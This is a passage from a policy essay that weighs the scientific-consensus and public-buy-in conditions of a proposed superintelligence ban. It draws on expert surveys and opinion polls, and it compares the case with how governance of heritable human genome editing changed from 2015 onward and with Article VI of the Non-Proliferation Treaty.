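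Scientists would also have to agree on a level of risk. The median of 5% in the 2023 survey is five million times Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million. Even a large majority for a low figure might not be enough. Suppose that 95% of experts put the risk from a proposed system at one in 1,000, and the other 5% put it at one in two. Most people would call that a broad consensus, but the average estimate is

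0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 2.6%,

which is 26 times what the majority believes and more than Yoshua Bengio would accept. A government could reasonably ignore the dissenters if they knew little about the subject. It would be reckless to do so if they were the leading specialists in how AI systems deceive their testers, and a count of heads doesn't distinguish between the two.

The condition also requires agreement that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which is more demanding than agreement that it can be. A proof that a design works might be enough to show that it can be done safely, but to agree that it will be, scientists also have to trust the builders to follow the design, protect it from thieves and resist cutting corners when a rival is ahead. Suppose a design has a 99.99% chance of being safe if the builders follow it, and a 90% chance that they do. If any departure from the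 design is unsafe, the chance of a safe outcome is about 90%, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the builders. Computer scientists have no special expertise in predicting whether builders will follow a design, which is a question for people who study companies, espionage and governments.

The word "controllably" adds a separate test. A machine might be safe without being controllable if it looked after people well but ignored their instructions, and an obedient machine would still be unsafe in the hands of a dictator. Researchers and the public may not give these dangers the same weight. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released in September, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

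### Ways to establish a consensus

Surveys are the cheapest method, and researchers could repeat one every year to see whether opinion was converging. But respondents answer in a few minutes and may not have studied the design in question. Researchers also run surveys rarely. In November 2026, after three years of rapid progress, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 survey as its measure of human opinion.

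That paper reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. Such answers could matter one day, because in Daniel Kokotajlo's plan AI systems would do most of the safety research and might understand it better than any person. But the models learned from much the same text, so they are not independent experts, and agreement among AI systems about whether to build a more powerful one would reassure few "never" signatories.

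An assessment panel would examine the evidence instead of counting opinions. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988. Its volunteer authors review the published research and agree on how probable their findings are, and governments approve the summary line by line. The panel called human influence on the climate "discernible" in 1995 and "unequivocal" in 2021, so a similar body for superintelligence might take decades to reach a firm conclusion even if the evidence kept improving.

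The climate panel's scale would also be too coarse. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers any probability up to 1%, which is a million times Russell's limit. With line-by-line approval, a government determined to keep or end the ban could also hold out over the wording that mattered.

AI already has something similar in the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first full edition, published in January 2025 with contributions from about 100 experts, summarised the evidence without recommending policies. Later editions could record how far experts agreed that superintelligence was safe, but the report has no procedure for declaring a consensus. Bengio, who chairs the report, also signed the statement. Companies might think he is too cautious to judge fairly, and someone who wants a permanent ban might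 object that he hopes to see his own design approved.

A regulator can approve something while experts still disagree about it. In 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although none of its outside advisers had voted to accept the main trial as evidence that the drug worked. Under Russell's licensing system, a regulator could therefore approve a superintelligence without the consensus that the statement's first condition requires. A legislature could prevent this by forbidding the regulator to approve anything until an independent panel had found broad agreement among experts.

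Scher and colleagues, who wrote their treaty partly to describe what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice, suggest a more demanding test. Before governments lift the restrictions, they might require:

- a research field that has spent years successfully solving problems in making AI do what people intend
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
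- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution.

Leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. The proposal addresses the statement's phrase "will be done" better than a survey could, because it sets requirements for the builders as well as the design.

But a track record is hard to build under a ban, because the evidence can come only from weaker systems. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and would restrict research into better methods.

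A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the treaty, so two governments would in effect decide when the first condition was met. They might also end the ban without either of the statement's conditions being met. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who feared a secret project elsewhere might weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

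### The 2025 poll

Public buy-in is easier to measure, and the Future of Life Institute published a poll on superhuman AI three days before the statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that closely matches the statement's definition of superintelligence. The description mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks".

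The firm classed 64% of respondents as "not bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions, combining the 30% "never" and 34% "until" groups that Transformer reported. Another 16% were ambiguous, and 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The remaining 4% were presumably unsure.

The same people also answered a question about expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals across many tasks. 17% said nobody should ever develop it, and 40% would wait until it was controllable and safe. For superhuman AI, the "never" share was 13 points higher and the "until" share six points lower. The technology's greater power seems to have led some respondents to reject it altogether rather than just wait longer.

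The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), described the result in two ways. Its list of highlights correctly gave 64% as the total for "until" and "never". Further down, it attributed the 64% to people who wanted to wait for "scientific agreement" on safety, then mentioned "never" without a number, as if the 64% did not already include those respondents. Hardin's press release mentioned only "until".

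People who want superhuman AI never to exist also oppose building it before it is safe, so 64% is a fair estimate of support for a ban today. But it is a poor guide to what would happen after scientists confirmed that superhuman AI was safe, because nearly half of that 64% said they would still oppose it.

### Whether the "never" group could block consent

Suppose that scientists did confirm safety and that everybody outside the "never" group then accepted superintelligence. Support would be 34 + 16 + 16, or 66%. That is comfortably more than half and just short of two thirds, so the meaning of "strong" decides whether the "never" group has a veto. In general, if *n* is the share who say "never", *u* the share with no recorded view and *t* the required level of support, the "never" group can block consent when

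1 − *n* − *u* < *t*.

The result also depends on whether one counts the missing 4% as not supporting the change, leaves them out of the calculation, or assumes they agree with the majority.

| Support required | Missing 4% count against (66%) | Missing 4% left out (69%) | Missing 4% agree (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Three fifths | Enough | Enough | Enough |
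| Two thirds | Just short | Enough | Enough |
| Three quarters | Short | Short | Short |

With a two-thirds threshold, the gap is also smaller than the poll's margin of error, so a second survey on the same day could have had the opposite result. With a three-quarters threshold, the "never" group is large enough to block approval however the responses are counted.

Even on the generous assumption that the 32% who were ambiguous or in favour all consented, a simple majority would need just over 18 of the 34 percentage points in the "until" group. If only half of the ambiguous group consented, it would need more than 26. Respondents in the "until" group asked for confirmation of safety, and many might not trust whoever provided it.

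On the other hand, some people who say "never" might change their minds. The poll didn't ask for their reasons, but other surveys suggest they vary. YouGov (2026) found that 22% of Americans agreed that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. People who refuse for that reason might relent if they came to believe a particular system was safe. Others object on principle. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26.5% of 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025 thought it wrong to create AI whatever its benefits, while 49.5% disagreed. That question covered all AI, including software that recommends films, so part of the 30% may reflect a dislike of AI in general.

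"Strong" public buy-in has no standard definition. Referendums often need only a simple majority, while an amendment to the US Constitution needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. A "not yet" signatory has a reason to favour a simple majority, and a "never" signatory has a reason to favour the higher threshold. Geneticists who faced a similar problem with "broad societal consensus" on human genome editing eventually dropped the phrase.

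### Polls from 2026

Later polls do little to refine the 30% estimate, because most asked about either waiting or refusing and did not offer both options. Their results also vary widely with the wording.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a February poll of 1,004 likely voters, tested a principle close to the institute's own statement. It said superintelligence should remain prohibited "until" there was a broad scientific consensus that it "can be done" safely, with strong public support, where the statement has "not lifted before" and "will be done". Of those who answered, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. Agreeing was also the best option for respondents who never wanted superintelligence, so the 69% again combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would eventually lift it. Only 14% were unsure about another principle in the poll, that operators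 must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly, so people seem to have found the prohibition harder to judge.

Agreement was higher still in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. There, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. The poll then offered a temporary ban on any AI more powerful than existing systems, to last until research had proved such systems safe. Respondents compared it first with no regulation and then with mandatory safety standards:

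| Choice | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for the same ban fell by 42 points when respondents were offered a better alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as a refusal of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. At least 48% of respondents must have both agreed that companies should wait for control and preferred standards to a ban. They may have seen no contradiction, since the standards included measures to stop AI from evading human control.

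This ban was much broader than the statement's because it would stop the next ordinary commercial model, so support for prohibiting superintelligence could be higher than 21%. The result still suggests that some of the support for prohibition in other polls comes from people who would be satisfied with regulation and might leave the coalition once they got it.

Two polls from September 2026 asked about outright opposition to superintelligence. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that Bryson Gillette had found 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed to companies building it. Those voters could still accept a careful public project later, as could people who oppose a race. Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill Sen. Bernie Sanders had just announced, which would ban superintelligence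 permanently and pause other advanced AI until a regulator had set safety rules. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with majority support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. This is the best evidence that a permanent ban can attract a majority, but it is unclear how many respondents wanted the permanent ban and how many mainly wanted the pause.

When pollsters asked about AI in general, fewer people wanted to stop it. In a Quinnipiac University poll with four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. The figure in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which comes from an AP-NORC poll, happens to match the headline number in the 2025 poll,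 but people in either camp, or in neither, could think AI is moving too fast.

Sponsors can influence poll results without dishonesty because they choose what respondents compare. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban, asked people to rate one by itself. The AI Policy Institute asked people to compare a ban with mandatory standards and concluded that voters prefer standards. Coverage isn't always independent either. When Transformer reported the 2025 poll, it disclosed that the Future of Life Institute was a donor to its publisher. The two universities had no campaign behind their polls, but they asked different questions, so their lower figures don't prove that the sponsors' figures were too high.

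### Whether the public would follow the scientists

The second condition, strong public buy-in, might be easier to meet once there was a broad scientific consensus, the first condition. In the 2025 poll, international scientific organisations and national regulators were the most popular choices to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. Eom and colleagues found that people wanted 57% of the public debate about AI policy to focus on science and 42% on the public's values. Many Americans would probably take a scientific consensus seriously if they believed scientists had reached it freely.

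But about one in five people in the 2025 poll trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The figure was 30% among those most concerned about AI's long-term effects, so they would be especially hard to reassure. AI companies would find it even harder than others to reassure people, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies.

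Informing the public might not increase support either, and could harden opposition. Bryson Gillette tested what respondents knew about current AI and found that 72% of those with high scores did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But 52% of respondents employed in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development.

All these polls also leave out most of the people a superintelligence would affect. If the United States and China governed the ban together, as Scher and colleagues propose, American opinion would be only part of the relevant public opinion, and the Chinese government might not permit an open campaign on the question. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the treaty do not include a public vote in any country.

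The signatories could have chosen a question, a threshold and a panel without deciding whether the ban should ever end. A signatory who wants the ban to be permanent can accept a rule that two thirds of voters must approve ending it, and still campaign against approval. Such a rule would also be easier to negotiate now than later, because neither camp yet knows whom it would favour. Once polls showed support at 60%, each camp would know which definition of "strong" public support helped its side.

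## Human genome editing, where similar conditions have been tested since 2015

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos and using them to start a pregnancy, so that the child and later generations can inherit the change. Somatic editing changes other cells, such as blood stem cells, and affects only the patient.

In December 2015, the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. Three years earlier, scientists had turned CRISPR, part of a bacterial defence system, into a cheap and precise tool for editing DNA. The summit's organising committee called it "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing", meaning editing that descendants can inherit, "unless and until" two conditions were met (National Academies, *On Human Gene Editing*, 2015). Researchers had to resolve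 the relevant questions of safety and efficacy, and there had to be "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

Ten years later, the superintelligence statement set similar conditions, requiring scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The summit committee, however, wanted researchers to solve the safety problems, not just to agree that they had. It also wanted a consensus on each proposed use, so a society could accept editing to prevent a fatal disease and still refuse it for height or intelligence. And it let scientists keep editing embryos in the laboratory as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy, whereas the superintelligence statement would prohibit development itself.

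The committee also wanted clinical use "revisited on a regular basis", and the academies followed up with more summits and reports, which show what became of each condition. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, more than 3,000 scientists from over 50 countries took part in the first summit. But the committee had only 12 members and spoke only for itself.

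### Early opposition in the United States

*Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) traces the American dispute back to 1983, when 51 religious leaders and theologians signed a letter making a moral case against engineering the human germline. The activist Jeremy Rifkin's organisation published it. In 1985, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, took a milder line and announced that it would not "at present" consider proposals for such changes. That sentence, which three members of a working group had drafted over lunch, survived with minor changes for 34 years. It lost its force in 2019 because the NIH abolished the committee, not because anybody had decided that it was time to consider such proposals.

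Congress set a firmer American barrier in the budget for 2016, with a clause that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from acknowledging an application to produce heritable changes in humans. Walters and colleagues conclude that the clause in effect bans heritable editing in the United States. But the clause is part of a spending bill, so it lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

By the time of the summit, scientists had divided too. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and Marcy Darnovsky, who runs the American campaign group Center for Genetics and Society, describe the division in The Hastings Center's *Scientists Disagree About the Ethics and Governance of Human Germline Editing*. In March 2015, scientists associated with the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies developing gene therapies, called heritable editing "dangerous and ethically unacceptable".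 They feared that even medical uses would lead to enhancement, and they suggested a voluntary moratorium. A week later, a group convened by Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, stressed the hope of curing genetic disease and avoided the word "moratorium". Both groups thought it too early to go ahead, so both could accept "unless and until".

### How the consensus condition disappeared

The requirement for societal consensus stayed in the academies' texts for 14 months. In February 2017, a committee formed by the two American academies that had co-hosted the summit published *Human Genome Editing*, which lists ten criteria for allowing clinical trials. Most are medical. For example, editing must be the only reasonable way to prevent a serious disease, and it must convert the gene to a version that is already common and associated with ordinary health. The criteria also call for "broad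 ongoing participation and input" by the public, but they don't require its agreement.

The committee thought that people who disagreed about the technology might still accept the same list of criteria. Supporters could see it as responsible science, and doubters might find it strict enough to prevent the harms they feared. Outright opponents might conclude that the criteria would have "the effect of preventing all clinical trials". An opponent who endorsed the list for that reason would be much like someone who signed the superintelligence statement believing that scientists will never agree.

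In the Center for Genetics and Society's *New Human Gene Editing Report is "Unsettling and Disappointing"*, Darnovsky rejected the recommendations as "a green light" for engineering future children. Her group quoted the committee as concluding that trials "should be permitted", although the next words in the report's summary are "only if". Her stronger complaint was that the academies' summit had asked for a broad societal consensus and the new report did not.

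*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reports that the German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, saw a change in experts' views. They had once ruled out heritable editing while its risks were unknown, but had come to consider it "permissible if risks are accurately determined". Knowing the risks had gone from a necessary condition to a sufficient one, and the condition of public agreement had disappeared. Readers of the superintelligence statement also treat necessary conditions as sufficient when they infer that a ban should end once its conditions are met.

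Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics took a similar position in July 2018, concluding that heritable editing "could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances", according to *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*. It attached preconditions and, like the American committee, wanted extensive public participation.

### He Jiankui and the second summit

In November 2018, on the eve of the second summit in Hong Kong, the organisers learned that the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had edited embryos that developed into twin girls. He had targeted the gene CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. David Baltimore, the Nobel Prize-winning biologist who chaired both summit committees, called the experiment "irresponsible" from the stage and spoke of "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". A Chinese court later sentenced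 He to three years in prison.

Baltimore and Lovell-Badge recall in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community* that the 2015 text guided the organisers' response. Its conditions had plainly not been met, so the organisers could condemn He by an existing standard, although that standard had not stopped him. The committee's first response, the National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018), cited the 2017 report as guidance on when trials might be permissible.

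Two days later, the committee condemned the experiment but relaxed its position. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalled that the previous committee had found clinical use irresponsible "at that time", but left out the two conditions. The committee still opposed clinical trials for the moment, but thought it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards them, the steps for taking a technique from the laboratory to patients. Its criteria included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects". It did not ask for a public consensus, and expected that "public acceptability will likely vary among jurisdictions". On that view, a country whose people were willing could go ahead without waiting for the rest.

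In December, the presidents of the two American academies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published an editorial in *Science*. Michigan Public (2018) reported that they wanted global standards quickly, partly to keep the public's trust that genome editing would someday treat disease. Baylis and Darnovsky noticed that the presidents called for "broad scientific consensus", whereas the 2015 committee had asked for "broad societal consensus". By changing one word, the presidents had given scientists the public's part in the decision. The superintelligence statement also uses the phrase "broad scientific consensus", but it makes public buy-in a separate condition.

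### The moratorium call of 2019

In March 2019, 18 scientists and bioethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They included Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who had helped develop CRISPR, and Eric Lander, president of the Broad Institute, a large American genetics centre. According to *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (2019), they did not want a permanent ban. Governments would pledge to allow no heritable editing for a fixed period, for which "five years might be appropriate". A country that later wanted to approve a use would have to give public notice, take part in an international assessment of whether the use was justified, and make sure the use had broad support at home.

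The Los Angeles Times (2019) described the proposal as a temporary stop with no firm expiry. That is compatible with the fixed five-year period, because the end of that period would not by itself make any use acceptable. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, endorsed the call and told the newspaper that this was the US government's position. UNESCO's bioethics committee had already recommended a moratorium in 2015, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*.

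Baltimore opposed the moratorium, though he agreed that heritable editing was not yet safe or medically justifiable. He had called such a ban "draconian" and "antithetical to the goals of science", and he hoped that editing would one day spare people from disease. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, thought that national laws already amounted to a global ban, and worried that a formal moratorium could cost researchers funding. Jin-Soo Kim, who had served on the 2018 committee, believed that investigating and punishing He Jiankui would do more good. Lander agreed that something like a moratorium already existed, and wanted his colleagues to "embrace the M-word" and discuss what should come next.

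In 2019 these scientists all opposed making edited babies, but they disagreed over what to call that position. The name mattered to them because it affected what people would expect later. "Moratorium" implied that someone would have to justify ending it, while "pathway" implied that researchers would go ahead once they had completed the steps.

The quarrel divided the people who had written the 2015 text. Four of the 12 members of the 2015 committee, Lander, Baylis, Paul Berg and Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker, signed the call for a moratorium. Five others, including Baltimore and Doudna, had served on the 2018 committee that proposed the pathway, and none of the 12 did both. They had stayed united behind the "unless and until" sentence for about three years, until He's experiment made it urgent to decide what to do next.

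The moratorium proposal also brought back the condition that the academies had dropped, but applied it country by country. It called for "broad societal consensus in the nation" about each use. The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'* responded that such consensus was unachievable because people disagree about matters as basic as the moral standing of an embryo. If that is right, a government that insists on consensus has adopted a permanent ban, whether or not it intended to. But a government can still require public consent by setting a lower bar, such as a referendum or a two-thirds vote.

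### The case for a permanent ban

People who want heritable editing banned permanently can cite a treaty. Article 13 of the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which opened for signature in 1997, allows changes to the human genome only for medical purposes, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. The rule has no condition for lapsing, so the ban is permanent for the roughly 30 countries that have joined, unless they amend the treaty or withdraw from it. Britain never signed. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* adds that dozens of countries prohibit heritable editing by law. Baylis and Darnovsky accuse the academy presidents of ignoring both the treaty and those laws.

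Safety is not their main argument. They fear a society divided into "genetic haves and have-nots", and they insist that people must decide whether to alter future generations before anyone discusses how. In 2020, they and other academics and campaigners published the Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing, which called for a "course correction" in the debate. The statement argues that heritable editing would not treat any existing patient, because it would create a new person with edited genes. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have an unaffected child by testing embryos and choosing one without the mutation.

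This resembles the argument that superintelligence is unnecessary because controllable tools could provide its benefits. But the benefit of heritable editing is easier to estimate. For a few couples, every embryo would inherit the disease, so editing could be their only way to have a healthy child who is genetically related to both of them. A defender of the permanent ban has to argue that the danger to society outweighs these couples' wish, or that they should use a donor or adopt.

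In November 2026, the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan made a different argument against the prohibition. In *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical*, they argue that new molecular methods could make heritable edits reversible, which undermines the traditional objection to them. One of the 2015 committee's concerns was that genetic changes would be hard to remove once they had entered the population. Reversible edits might address that concern, but not the fear of genetic inequality, since wealthy families would have little reason to reverse an advantage.

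Supporters of a lasting prohibition have worked with people who want a temporary one. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Proposed Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing is a Welcome First Step*, Darnovsky greeted the 2019 call for a moratorium as a "much-needed first step", although it was explicitly not a call for a permanent ban. Baylis signed both that call and the Geneva Statement. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing*, she describes herself as a "strong and steady advocate" of societal consensus as the threshold for heritable editing, which suggests that she might accept a use that met it. She and Darnovsky could cooperate without agreeing on what would follow a societal consensus, because both thought that scientists were trying to decide without one.

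### The 2020 commission and the third summit

After the He affair, the American academies and Britain's Royal Society set up a commission with members from ten countries and asked it to concentrate on the science. In the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the commission kept the phrase "unless and until" but applied it only to safety. It said nobody should try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had shown that they could make precise changes reliably and without unwanted ones. It also recommended "extensive societal dialogue" before any country decided whether to permit the procedure. In the accompanying text it went further, writing that there must be "widespread societal engagement and approval", but it considered the question of how to secure that approval beyond its charge.

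The commission also made the safety condition far more exact. It would limit the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene. Couples would qualify only if all their embryos would be affected, or if they could expect 25% or fewer to be unaffected and had already tried embryo testing without success. Before a pregnancy, doctors would have to take cells from each embryo and find the intended edit in every cell, with no sign of unintended edits. A regulator could check all this. The commission produced no comparable test for public approval, so a country that wanted to proceed would not know what evidence of approval to require.

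At the third summit, held in London in March 2023, the organisers still considered heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) set minimum conditions of "reasonable standards for safety and efficacy", legal approval and rigorous oversight. It called public discussion important for resolving whether anyone should use the technology at all, but did not make the outcome of that discussion a condition. In a democracy, legal approval partly makes up for this because elected representatives would have to vote for it. It is still a lower bar than consensus, because a narrow majority can pass a law that nearly half the country opposes.

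About 400 people attended the London summit, but its organisers wrote the conclusions. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit* reports that participants received the text by email towards the end of the three days, before Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the committee, read it aloud. According to Inf'OGM, the international coalition Stop Designer Babies found the summit "very disappointing in many respects" because participants hardly discussed the values at stake.

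### New pressure to go ahead

In May 2025, three organisations that represent the cell and gene therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium on editing the human germline. Their reasons were the lack of evidence on safety, the small number of uses for which other treatments would not do, and "the absence of global ethical consensus" (International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy [ISCT], 2025). The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) traces the call to a conference two months earlier that included bioethicists and religious leaders as well as scientists. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the moratorium would have no legal force, although the organisations hoped it would guide legislatures.

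The alliance's members have a commercial reason to support a ban as well as an ethical one. They develop somatic treatments for existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against those treatments too. Wei Wensheng, a CRISPR researcher at Peking University, gave a similar reason for signing the 2019 call, saying he did not want the controversy to overshadow the "rightful use" of gene therapy. The superintelligence statement has few supporters of this kind, because no large AI company has yet concluded that a ban would protect its other products.

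The ten-year term soon became less definite. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the case for a moratorium but wanted it to last "at least the next 10 years", until robust ethical and legal frameworks were in place. The 2023 pause letter on AI had similarly combined a minimum term with a condition. In both cases, people who want to proceed can cite the date even if those who want to wait argue that the condition hasn't been met.

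In 2025, the American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced that they would work on heritable editing. That November, the three organisations restated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), citing "commercial efforts to normalize" the practice. They rejected the claim that heritable editing should go ahead because "the technology is ready".

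The technology did improve. *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (Irish Times, 2026) reported in June that researchers had edited human embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA and often works better than earlier CRISPR methods. The same technique had saved a baby with a potentially lethal disorder the year before. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) described the edited embryos as single cells. Editing that early could help with one of the main safety problems, which is that only some of an embryo's cells may carry the change. Because the 2015 committee had allowed laboratory research to continue, scientists could make progress on safety while the public was no closer to a consensus.

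A government body can still restore the public's role, as one did in South Africa. In 2024, the country's National Health Research Ethics Council included a section on heritable editing in its guidelines. It withdrew the section the following year, after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected and asked for wider consultation. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes the national dialogue that followed in October 2026 on the circumstances, "if any", in which the country should allow the practice. That month, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued for standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

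### Who rewrote the conditions

| Year | Text | Safety | Public agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First summit | Safety and efficacy issues resolved | Broad societal consensus on each use |
| 2017 | US academies' report | Credible data on risks and benefits | Participation and input |
| 2018 | Second summit | Risks addressed | No consensus required; acceptability expected to vary by country |
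| 2019 | Moratorium call | International assessment of each use | Broad societal consensus within the country |
| 2020 | International commission | Precise and reliable editing, with detailed tests | Dialogue recommended; approval mentioned but left to others |
| 2023 | Third summit | Reasonable standards met | Legal approval, while debate continues |
| 2025 | Ten-year moratorium call | Evidence still lacking | Global ethical consensus still lacking |

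Public agreement was the first condition the academies weakened, and they never fully restored it. Only people outside their committees brought back the requirement for consensus, in 2019 and 2025. The academies could make these changes because they convened the meetings, chose the members and published the results. They didn't need permission from the 12 people who had written the original sentence, four of whom later campaigned from outside. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge defend the revisions, arguing that such texts are "not meant to be set in stone" and should change as science and society do.

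The societal consensus condition may also have disappeared because nobody was responsible for assessing it, without a grab for control or even a decision to abolish it. Scientists wrote most of these texts, and they know how to make a safety standard more precise. They had no comparable way to measure societal consensus, and the 2020 commission lacked the mandate to try.

The weaker wording has not so far weakened the ban. The 2020 commission found that no country had decided to allow clinical use, and Baltimore and Lovell-Badge later knew of no attempts after He's, although they were reluctant to credit the summits. National laws probably did more. China, for example, made it a crime in 2021 to implant edited embryos. But if a proposal met the medical criteria, opponents could no longer object that it lacked the societal consensus the academies had previously required.

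For the superintelligence coalition, public buy-in therefore looks like the condition more likely to be dropped. The Future of Life Institute can't edit the sentence that people signed, but a legislature could leave safety to an expert panel, and the panel could decide that public consent is outside its remit. Signatories who count on the public to refuse superintelligence have the most to lose from that. They could reduce the risk by insisting that the law require a vote, which a panel could not remove.

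Genome editing has been an easy test in one respect, because few couples needed the technology and few investors were interested before 2025. Superintelligence would attract far more money and government rivalry, so the pressure to loosen its conditions would probably be greater. Genome editing also provides no evidence of how the "never" and "not yet" camps would behave once both conditions were met. The 2015 committee divided over the word "moratorium" while both conditions were still unmet, and most people on both sides wanted the ban to end some day.

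## Nuclear disarmament and Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Both nuclear abolitionists and arms controllers have supported the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons since it opened for signature in 1968. Abolitionists want every country to give up its nuclear weapons. Arms controllers concentrate on shrinking arsenals, keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries small and lowering the risk of war. Some arms controllers also want abolition one day, while others think deterrence will remain necessary.

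The treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 members. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI gives them a promise about disarmament.

Under Article VI, each member "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on measures towards nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for "general and complete disarmament" with strict international supervision. General and complete disarmament would cover conventional forces as well as nuclear weapons.

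Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, quotes the scholar Matthew Harries, who thinks Article VI's main political contribution was to show that the inequality between states with nuclear weapons and states without them "was intended to be temporary". But Article VI sets no date for ending that inequality.

### Why the article promises only negotiations

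The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the first joint draft of the treaty in August 1967 and mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. American officials already knew this might not be enough; one had warned in April that countries without nuclear weapons feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed moving disarmament into the body of the treaty (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting*, 1967). He accepted that demanding specific disarmament measures would kill the treaty, and that the nuclear powers could not promise to conclude future agreements with one another. But he argued that they could promise to start negotiations and pursue them in good faith. He called this an "imperfect obligation" because it carried no sanctions, but thought it was worth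 more than a statement of intention.

In the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (1967), Canada's delegate, E. L. M. Burns, doubted that a duty to negotiate was any better than a declared intention. He opposed making non-proliferation wait for disarmament, comparing this to refusing to vaccinate healthy people against smallpox until doctors had cured the sick. He also complained that the United Nations resolution guiding the talks used imprecise language that often meant different things to the countries that had voted for it.

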